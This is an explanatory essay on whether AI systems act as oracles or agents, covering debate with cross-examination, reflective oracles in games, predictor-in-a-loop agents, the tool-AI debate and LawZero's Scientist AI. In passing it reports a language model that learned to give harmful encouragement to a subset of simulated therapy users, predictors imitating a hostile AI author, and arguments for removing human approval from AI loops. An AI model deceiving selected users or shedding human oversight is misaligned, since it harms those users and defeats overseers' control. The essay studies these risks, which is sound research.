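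AI researchers have applied these results to debate. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two systems to argue in front of a human judge, and showed that with optimal play, a judge with polynomial time could settle any question in PSPACE. A debater can still exploit an ambiguous word by choosing its meaning after hearing the objection. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on their 2019 work at OpenAI, describes a remedy called cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later argument and so can't choose a meaning to suit it.

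*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) used a form of cross-examination in which one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step. It found that for essentially every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling that length adds only a constant number of bits.

The classic theorems don't carry over directly to questions about human preferences. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that IP = PSPACE can fail if the computation has access to a black box, such as a person's judgement of an answer. The summation example suggests why, because the verifier evaluated the formula at $x = 10$, although the original claim concerned only 0 and 1. A person can say whether an essay is good (1) or bad (0), but not what the formula for her judgement would give at 10. The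 paper's solution is to make two provers compete, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

### Fixed answers can still deceive

A fixed function can still serve somebody's goal, as the printed timetable with false times does. Fortnow and colleagues describe their oracle as "attempting to convince" the machine, and their soundness condition has to hold for every possible table, including one that someone filled in to deceive the machine.

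Cross-checks catch lies that contradict each other or something the verifier can look up. In the summation example, the verifier had the formula and could compute $h(10,7)$. A traveller often has no such independent check. If a timetable lists every departure, arrival and connection ten minutes late, its entries are consistent, and she will discover the error only by going to the station.

A fixed function can also treat people differently if their questions differ. Williams and colleagues trained a language model on simulated therapy users, a few of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those few from their descriptions. It needed no memory of earlier conversations, because the clues were in the current one. Repeating a question in a fresh conversation would expose such a model only if the new wording removed or changed those clues.

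Adapting to earlier questions does not show that a system has a goal either. If a traveller asks for the next train to Leeds and then types "and the one after that?", a railway program has to remember her first question to answer the second. It can still print the true departure time, whatever she does with the answer.

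## What happens when agents consult an oracle about one another?

Turing's oracle solves mathematical problems, whose answers stay the same no matter who hears them. Players in a game have a harder time predicting each other, because each player's choice may depend on what it expects the other to do.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. If each program tries to predict the other in the obvious way, by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a choice.

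A better prediction method wouldn't help. If the first program were certain to play heads, the second would predict this and play tails, and the first would predict that and play tails too. The programs therefore can't both make definite choices and predict each other correctly. A halting oracle, which tells whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't solve the problem either, because it lets a program predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that consult the halting oracle.

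### An oracle for questions about its own users

Fallenstein and colleagues solve this with a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Let $M$ be a program that can toss coins and query the oracle $O$, and suppose that it always stops and outputs 0 or 1. A question consists of $M$ and a threshold $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$. The oracle is reflective if, for every such question,

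$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 1, \qquad P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 0,$$

where $M^O$ is the output of $M$ when it runs with this oracle, and 1 means "yes". If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any odds. Each call gets a fresh, independent draw.

This freedom at the threshold avoids a version of the liar paradox. Consider a program that asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the program would always output 1. So the probability has to be exactly 1/2, which the oracle can produce by tossing a fair coin to choose its answer.

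The same problem arises with the bridge that everybody avoids when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more. No single number was a self-consistent forecast for it. Suppose the drivers instead ask a reflective oracle whether a jam is more likely than not, and all act on the same answer. The oracle can answer "yes" half the time, and the bridge then jams half the time. The oracle is right about the probability before it draws its answer, but the answer doesn't help the drivers, because every "yes" leads to a clear bridge and every "no" leads to a jam.

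To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the other the probability that each program outputs 1. They then define how to revise any such pair.

1. If the second table puts a program's probability above the threshold in a question, the revised answer is 1, and if below, it is 0. If the two are equal, any probability of answering 1 is allowed.
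2. To revise a program's probability, run the program for one step and look up the probability for its new state. If the step is a coin toss or an oracle call, average over the possible results.

A reflective oracle is a pair of tables that is one of its own allowed revisions. The proof that one exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers maps that assign a set of points to each point. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because the first rule makes the answers jump and sometimes allows a range of them. Kakutani's theorem requires each set to be convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members. If the oracle had to answer a definite 0 or 1 at the threshold, the set of allowed answers would contain nothing between them, so it wouldn't be convex and the proof would fail.

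### Pennies and roads

An agent with two possible actions needs only one call to the oracle. Let $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ be its expected utility from each action, on a scale from 0 to 1, with everyone else's programs left as they are. Fallenstein and colleagues describe an auxiliary program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}.$$

The program $E$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". The description of $E$ includes the other agents' programs, but each of those also makes only one oracle call and then stops, so there is no infinite regress.

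In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let $r$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second player choose it. The first player wins with probability $q$ by playing heads and $1-q$ by playing tails, so its auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability $q$. The second player's program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the first player would always play heads, so the second would always play tails and $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 1. So $q$ must be 1/2. The second player randomises only when $1-r$ is exactly 1/2, so $r$ must be 1/2 too. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer both players' questions with a fair coin toss. The players end up in the game's only Nash equilibrium, and all their randomness comes from the oracle.

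Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Both get a utility of 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they collide. If $r$ and $q$ are now their probabilities of keeping left, the auxiliary programs output 1 with probabilities $q$ and $r$. The oracle can answer consistently in three ways.

| Oracle's answers to the two drivers | What the drivers do | Chance of passing safely |
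|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Both keep left | 100% |
| Always "no" | Both keep right | 100% |
| "Yes" half the time, independently | Each picks a side at random | 50% |

This game illustrates a general result from Fallenstein and colleagues, though they don't discuss the game itself. In games of this kind, every reflective oracle leads the agents to a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to it.

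### Settling the equilibrium

The reflective oracle has no utility function, yet it determines which side of the road the drivers use. Their preferences rule out some patterns, such as one always keeping left while the other always keeps right, but three patterns remain possible.

Which equilibrium the oracle picks can matter a great deal to the drivers. Suppose the left side has potholes. The game still has three equilibria. Both drivers get 1 if they keep right and only 1/2 if they keep left. In the third, each keeps right with probability 1/3, and both expect only 1/3. An oracle that sends everyone to the left is as accurate as one that sends everyone to the right, just as several answers to one user's question can all be self-consistent. The drivers couldn't tell from the oracle's accuracy whether its prediction had been chosen by someone who profits from the potholes, such as a mechanic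 who repairs suspensions.

A reflective oracle can do less than a mediator that recommends actions. A mediator could toss one coin to send two drivers both left or both right, but the oracle draws each answer independently, so it can't coordinate the drivers' random choices this way.

The drivers also have to consult the same oracle. If one uses an oracle from the first row of the table and the other uses one from the second, they collide, even though each oracle would be right if both drivers consulted it. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. They find it hard to see what would justify assuming that all players share the same oracle, but speculate that the assumption might be reasonable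 for members of a common culture or for subagents within a single mind.

### Learning about other learners

The drivers knew each other's programs, but players usually have to learn what others do by watching them. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that repeat forever. They assumed that each player updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, acts optimally on them, and has a "grain of truth" in them, meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategies the others really use. They proved that play then eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies.

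It is hard to find a broad set of strategies for which this works, because the best response to beliefs about the set has to be in the set too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some round $t$, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the different values of $t$, its best strategy has the same form. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

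Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a longer list changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Extending that list changes the first player's best strategy in turn. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to itself, which is another fixed point.

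Leike and colleagues use the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with coin tosses and a shared reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy. It also includes the strategy of a player that spreads its beliefs over the whole set, because that player can use the oracle to calculate its predictions and then to compare its actions.

Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no large set could work. For one of them, Foster and Young added a small random amount to each payoff in a game such as matching pennies. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players never randomise, and each could exploit the other's pattern if it learned to predict it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly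 equal in value. This answers the theorem, but exact ties would be hard to maintain on a real computer, which rounds numbers.

Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know the game and didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the proof. In matching pennies, players who know the rules and care almost entirely about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time.

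Players who don't know the game can keep using a poor strategy indefinitely, as Leike and colleagues show with another example of matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third, although either could win every round by adapting to the other. Neither changes strategy, because each started out nearly certain that any change would bring zero reward forever. Both accurately predict what will happen if they carry on, but they never learn that they are wrong about the alternatives because they never try them.

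Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This makes the player explore enough to correct such mistakes. In any computable game, if all players do this, the probability that each one's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma need not learn to cooperate, since always defecting is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

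### Agents that predict themselves

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents compare their actions while holding everyone else's choices fixed, so two identical agents would both defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues instead study "embedded" agents, whose beliefs are about whole worlds that include themselves. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose.

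Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks that its copy will match its choice with probability $s$, it expects $2s$ from cooperating and

$$s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 2s$$

from defecting. It therefore cooperates if $s$ is above 3/4. An agent that holds its copy's choice fixed always gains 1 by defecting. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is rational, and no forecast of the copy's behaviour can settle that.

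Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative to the reflective oracle, the reflective universal inductor. Users ask it whether the next symbol in a sequence has probability above $p$. Its probabilities average over programs that can themselves consult the inductor, with more weight on simpler ones. This makes it more like a trained sequence predictor than the reflective oracle is. But all its users must share the same initial beliefs, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan over an infinite future.

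Embedded agents with a grain of truth provably converge to a new, subjective kind of equilibrium. This result is weak in games with unknown rewards, because any combination of deterministic strategies can be such an equilibrium if the players have suitable untested beliefs, as when play gets stuck in matching pennies.

### Computable only in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep producing guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. In general, nobody can tell when a guess is close enough.

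Their program works through a numbered list of all possible questions. At stage $k$ it has a table of answers to the first $k$ questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It checks the table by running the programs in those questions for up to $k$ steps. If the table passes, the program looks for an extension to the next question that also passes, and if there is none, it goes back and tries a different table. It revisits each stage only finitely often, so the table at each stage eventually stops changing.

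An early table might send one driver left and the other right, because the search hasn't yet run their programs for long enough to find the mistake. Even two cars that run the same search could collide if they stopped it at different stages. The order in which the search tries the tables can also affect which oracle it eventually reaches, so a programmer's arbitrary choice of order could decide which side people drive on.

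Suitable answers are easier to find when a finite set of programs query the oracle only about one another and make a limited number of calls. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn this search into an ordinary game. Any algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium of the game also finds the answers. With $n$ questions and at most $B$ calls per program, the game has $n(2B+1)$ players, so ten questions and three calls per program would need 70 players.

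Leike and colleagues call their results "purely theoretical". Real systems that forecast one another have limited computing power, so they have to cut the regress short, perhaps by relying on what others did in the past. Past behaviour can then determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose drivers consult a predictor that its operator refits every month to the sides people used, and each driver takes the side it predicts the others are more likely to use. If 60% happened to keep left in the first month, everyone will keep left from the second month on, whether or not that side has potholes.

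## Can an oracle be turned into an agent, and an agent into an oracle?

A driver might ask a predictor which side of the road other people will use, then drive on that side. A few lines of code could follow the same procedure. If someone connects that code to the steering, the car pursues a goal, although the predictor still only answers questions.

### A predictor in a loop

The general construction needs a predictor, a list of actions and a goal $G$. Let $h$ be the record of everything that has happened so far. The program then does the following:

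1. For each available action $a$, ask the predictor for $P(G \mid h, do(a))$, the probability of the goal if the program takes that action.
2. Take the action with the highest probability.
3. Observe what happens and add it to $h$.
4. Go back to step 1.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is an early exchange on this question between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn imagined a "trivial 'master' program" that repeatedly queries an oracle about which packets to send to the internet to minimise atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky had in mind a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Both programs could use the same predictor.

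The question in step 1 is incomplete because the chance of success also depends on what the program does later. Suppose sacrificing a queen wins 90% of chess games if the player follows up correctly, but only 20% if an average player takes over. A predictor that learned from average players would answer about 20%, so the loop would never make the sacrifice. We could tell the predictor that the loop will choose the later moves, but those moves depend on the predictor's later answers, which brings back the regress from games between programs.

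The program can avoid this by asking about complete plans. With 10 actions and six steps, there are $10^6$ plans, or a million. If the program reconsiders after every step, it needs

$$10^6 + 10^5 + 10^4 + 10^3 + 10^2 + 10 = 1{,}111{,}110$$

queries, which take about 19 minutes at a thousand per second. A single pass through all the plans with 12 steps would take about 32 years.

Search reduces the number of queries. If the program builds plans one step at a time and keeps only the ten most promising at each step, it needs 10 queries for the first step and 100 for each of the other five, or 510 in total. But it may discard the best plan if that plan starts badly, as the queen sacrifice does. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) suggests A\* search for a route planner. A\* discards a partial route only if the full route would be too long even with an optimistic estimate for the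 remainder. Once the planner has a 30-minute route, it can ignore every route that starts with a 20-minute drive to a place at least 15 minutes from the destination.

A system that predicts well doesn't necessarily search well. As Yudkowsky points out, anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took about 30 years to produce an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20 moves. Tallinn's master program is therefore trivial only if the oracle can do the search itself or the list of options is short.

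### Where the goal sits

In Tallinn's example, changing "minimise" to "maximise" in the master program would make the system protect the oxygen. The predictor would still give the same answer to each question, so the goal is in the master program. The predictor is an oracle on its own and becomes part of an agent when the master program runs it.

A user can also put the goal in the question by asking, "Which packets would reduce the oxygen most?" The predictor then has to compare the packets itself, but it is still an oracle if it names the same packets whether the user plans to send them or block them.

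The wording of the question matters. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* distinguishes asking what happens if people carry out an action from asking what happens if the program outputs it. In the second case the options are messages, so the program searches for the message with the best effects on its reader. Yudkowsky repeats another commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will soon die whatever he does, and he ends his life in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. This program is an agent, even though it only produced text and the patient supplied the goal.

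The goal can also be in the predictor. Suppose a town council schedules petrol deliveries with a loop that relies on a forecaster, and the forecaster has learned in training to minimise its Brier loss. The loop would pursue the council's goal using forecasts chosen to make weekends predictable, and rewriting the loop wouldn't fix those forecasts.

### Predicting an agent

A loop can avoid most of its queries by asking the oracle "what would an expert do next?" An accurate prediction of the expert's action reflects the expert's planning, so the loop needs only one query per step, or six instead of 1,111,110. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern writes that the danger of planning inside a question-answering system seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, turned out to imitate agents well just by predicting text.

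The prediction can also reflect the expert's goals. Suppose the baker asks a predictor what an adviser would tell her, and the adviser secretly owns a building at site B. He would say "B" if she follows advice and "A" if she always does the opposite. An accurate predictor gives a different answer in each case, so its answer depends on her reaction, as an agent's would. The predictor may still be an oracle about the adviser, since training selected it only for accuracy. But if she treats the prediction as advice, she is taking advice from an agent with a stake in her decision.

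It can be hard to tell which agent a predictor is imitating. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls one part of this problem "simulation risk" and argues that asking a predictor for more adds to the risk, because it means conditioning on something less likely.

A made-up example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose a user asks for the text of a future research paper, and the predictor gives a 0.1% prior probability that a hostile AI wrote it. The AI could always write a paper of the requested quality. Human authors manage a good paper 10% of the time, but a complete solution to the problem only once in 10,000 attempts. If the user asks for a good paper, the probability that the author is the AI is about 1%. If she asks for a complete solution, it is

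$$\frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 91\%.$$

The predictor has no hostile aim in either case, but a faithful imitation of a hostile author's paper could contain any traps that author would have included. The risk depends heavily on the probability the predictor assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that when this probability is low, conditioning on a good outcome can still work much better than just hoping for one.

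### Extracting a model from an agent

To turn an agent into an oracle, we could try to extract what it has learned about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is possible for any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, even if its designers never gave it an explicit model. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
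- The probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ never changes.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random.
- People can give the agent any goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in order, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the switch", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For each of these goals, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

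The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,(1-P(s' \mid s,a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The extraction works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot is on an icy floor, and stepping forward from a certain square works 75% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the robot two ways to succeed:

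- press a red button, then try the step 100 times and succeed *at most* $k$ times; or
- press a blue button, then try the step 100 times and succeed *more than* $k$ times.

The robot can't control the ice, so it does best by choosing the more likely result. If $k$ is 60, it presses blue, and if $k$ is 90, it presses red. The experimenter tries each value of $k$ and finds that the robot switches from blue to red at 75, which gives an estimate of 75%. She then repeats this for other states and actions.

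Even an imperfect robot must switch at 75 if it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, because on either side of the switch the less likely result is less than 90% as likely as the other. Each goal has 201 sub-goals, one for the button and two for each attempt, so the general bound allows an error of about 4.6 percentage points.

The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its policy. For longer goals, a large enough $n$ makes the error as small as we like, even for an agent that usually fails.

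They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and see only part of the state. For agents that act at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising its actions.

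### Why a good model doesn't make an honest answerer

Once the experimenter has written down the robot's probabilities in a table, the table is an oracle, because its numbers stay the same whatever people do with them. The robot is still an agent. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows what the model contains.

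The program that picks a false train time for each traveller needs an accurate model of when the last train leaves, because otherwise it couldn't work out which false time would make her miss it. To extract the true time by the method above, somebody would have to get the program to pursue other goals, such as helping a traveller catch the train. If it still picked times to sell taxi rides during the test, it would fail at those goals and the theorem's guarantee wouldn't hold.

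The extracted model can also miss rare events. If a step has a 0.1% chance of breaking the robot, the bound in the example above allows an error of about 0.33 percentage points, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. A user who wants to know about unlikely disasters may learn little from an agent that is good at ordinary tasks.

### The tool AI debate

If a short loop is enough to turn an oracle into an agent, people may soon add one. The best-known debate about this began in 2012, when Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with dangerous AI, for neglecting what he called "tool AI". In his criticism, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while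 the agent carries out the action.

His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, and has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in almost all existing software, so they could do the same with much more capable systems. If a tool needed more data, it could show the user why instead of collecting the data itself.

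Yudkowsky replied that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. If a chess program recommends a pawn move, its full reason may be a tree of billions of positions. A user can read only a small part of that tree, and if the program chooses which part to show by predicting its effect on the user, it is selecting outputs for their consequences. In the terms used here, this would make Karnofsky's tool an agent at the explanation step, even if its search for the plan ignored the user. A fixed format, such as a map with travel times, avoids that problem, but a doctor would learn little from it about why a new molecule should cure a disease.

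He also pointed out that much software acts without asking anyone. Cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. A system administrator in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* describes writing a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

Gwern makes two arguments that competition will push tools toward agency. The first is that waiting for human approval limits speed. If approval takes half the time of each trading decision, removing every other delay can at most double the speed. The second is that a system that can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run often learns more from the same effort. He adds that an agent can match a tool by only communicating, provided it has enough data to learn when other actions don't help.

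The argument about speed is hard to dispute in fields such as trading. The argument about learning supports giving a system agency in gathering data, but an answering system could choose experiments for what they reveal and still answer questions without regard to the effects of its answers. An agent that only communicates isn't necessarily an oracle, because it may choose its words for their effects. It can match a tool's score, but matching it guarantees honest answers only if the score rewards honesty.

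Steve Byrnes (2019) defended research on oracles against Gwern's economic argument, although he added in 2022 that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. He argued that, whatever safe systems people have, they will at some point have to agree not to build the most powerful unsafe ones, and that this would be easier if they stopped at oracles. Auditors might be able to check compliance with a rule that advanced AI may only "output pixels onto a screen", whereas a limit on an agent's impact would be vague. He also hoped that turning an oracle into an agent would be technically harder than removing an agent's safeguards, though he wasn't sure how hard it would be.

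A commenter objected that people might follow whatever the system recommends. One of his examples is a robot that points out hostile snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers always trust it, giving the robot its own gun would barely change who gets shot.

### The same model as an assistant and as an agent

AI companies in 2025 and 2026 offer the same language models as chat assistants and as agents that edit code or use websites. In a chat, the model's text goes to a person, while in an agent it goes to a scaffold, which gives the model a task and a list of tools, runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to the conversation, and prompts the model to continue. This is the predictor in a loop, except that the scaffold prompts the model for the next step instead of posing a separate question about each action.

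The loop is short compared with the model, which supports Tallinn's view that the conversion is easy and counts against Byrnes's hope for a technical barrier. Companies also have strong reasons to make the conversion, as Gwern predicted. Some researchers build predictors mainly for agents to use. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) discusses learned simulators and video models with this use in mind, and says that a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

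Karnofsky was right that capable general systems could run in a mode that only displays answers, and many people use language models that way. But developers train these models on people's ratings and on whether they complete tasks, so training has already selected for outputs that get results. Limiting a model to a chat window without tools doesn't undo that training, so it doesn't make the model an oracle.

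### Where to draw the boundary

Whether a system counts as an oracle or an agent therefore depends on what we include in it. Suppose the fixed traffic predictor can estimate the chance of a jam for each setting of the traffic lights, and for each time a commuter might leave home.

| System | Output | Goal that shapes the output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | Chance of a jam | None | Oracle |
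| Predictor and a loop that controls the lights | Light settings | Fewer jams | Agent |
| Predictor and a commuter | Her departure time | Getting to work quickly | Agent |

The goal in the last row is the commuter's, and another user could use the same predictor for the opposite purpose. A robber who wants the police to get stuck could ask which light settings are most likely to cause a jam.

How much a user contributes depends on what she does with the answers. *Tools versus agents*, an early response to Karnofsky, describes a system that answers a request to prevent human suffering with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A user who reads both and chooses the cure adds a preference that was missing from her request. If she approves whichever plan is listed first, a line of code could replace her, and she and the system together behave like the loop.

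Adding users doesn't always produce a larger agent with a single goal. Gwern notes that route planners can make traffic worse by sending each driver along their own fastest route. The planner and a thousand drivers may then cause a jam that no driver wanted, so describing them together as an agent that seeks jams would be misleading.

People can reasonably draw the boundary in different places, depending on what they want to know. A commuter who wants to know whether a traffic forecast is honest should look at the predictor and its training. If the loop that controls the traffic lights has started sending cars down a side street, someone who lives there needs to look at the loop too, because an honest forecast won't tell her whether the loop's objective penalizes traffic outside her house.

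## Can a capable predictor be trained to have no stake in its answers?

A commuter who relies on a traffic forecast needs a predictor with no stake in how she reacts to it. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, is trying to build such a predictor, but one far more capable than a traffic model. Bengio and others proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a non-technical overview. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, summer 2026) argues mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

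### Three components of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Each component comes in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. Scientist AI is supposed to have high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

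Their idea of a preference is broader than the one used here. Suppose rain has a probability of 40%, and a programmer trains a forecaster on the logarithmic score but counts rainy days double. The best forecast is then

$$\frac{2 \times 0.4}{2 \times 0.4 + 0.6} \approx 57\%.$$

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier with such a double weight has a preference. Unless somebody chose the weight for its effect on readers, the forecaster is still an oracle by the definitions used here, because its answer doesn't depend on what anyone does with it. LawZero therefore wants an oracle in this sense whose answers are also free of arbitrary slants.

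### Recording who said what

People write to persuade and entertain as well as to inform, and much of what they write is false. A predictor trained to continue human text learns the falsehoods, along with the ways people pursue goals through language. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this through "contextualization", which turns most of the training text into records of who said what, where and when. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts.

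The predictor then has to infer whether each claim is true. Suppose the bridge jams on 10% of mornings, and a certain driver posts "the bridge is jammed" on 80% of the mornings when it is and 5% of the mornings when it isn't. After she posts, the probability of a jam is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 64\%.$$

If a hotel posts the same sentence every morning to keep its guests from leaving, the post gives the predictor no evidence, so the probability stays at 10%. A model that only imitated the posts would repeat the hotel's claim more often than the driver's.

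Whenever somebody asserts a claim, Bengio and colleagues require training to consider the claim's truth as a possible explanation for the assertion. The predictor therefore gets practice with factual statements even in fields where the data contain only people's claims. They expect facts to explain most of what people assert, since a single traffic jam can account for posts by many drivers in several languages. But they present this as a premise to test, and they list requirements for contextualization, the step that separates claims from measurements, without giving a finished algorithm. This step has to be very reliable, because the predictor would treat a false claim mislabeled as a measurement as certain evidence.

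### Approximating a posterior

The predictor, $Q$, learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is its context, $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data. The prior covers causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. If two theories remain equally probable, the posterior averages over them, and nothing pushes the predictor to find out which is right.

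The training loss $J(Q)$ is zero if $Q$ matches the posterior on every query, and positive otherwise. Unlike the Brier score, $J$ charges nothing for an honest answer, however uncertain the event, which removes the incentive behind the false petrol forecast. ("Honest" here means that the prior, the data and the class of models determine the answer, without regard to its effects. An honest answer can still be wrong.)

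A second trained component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might bear on a question. If the baker asks about site A, the Explainer might propose "the river floods", and the system would then average the predictor's answers for the cases where it does and does not flood. The user can see which statements the answer relied on. Training penalises answers that conflict, as the model's answers to the baker did. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two components a generator and an estimator, compare them to a prover and a verifier. The Explainer can suggest misleading or self-serving arguments without doing much damage, provided the predictor judges them neutrally.

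Nobody can compute a posterior of this size exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore claim accuracy only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and assume that training converges to the posterior on the questions people ask.

### Training without feedback from the world

In consequence-invariant training, no training signal depends on what happens when people use the predictor's answers. This rules out training on users' ratings, or releasing five versions and keeping the one that does best. The predictor still learns to treat its own answers as interventions and forecast their effects, but it is never rewarded for those effects.

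Developers can add what they observe after release to the dataset for a later training run. A series of Scientist AIs would then resemble the traffic predictor that its operator refits every month, which counts as an oracle only if nobody uses the results to choose between designs. Bengio and colleagues rule out letting deployment outcomes influence the selection of future predictors, but a laboratory might find it hard to follow this rule for years. For example, if customers complained about one version's forecasts and the laboratory went back to an earlier design, deployment outcomes would have influenced the selection.

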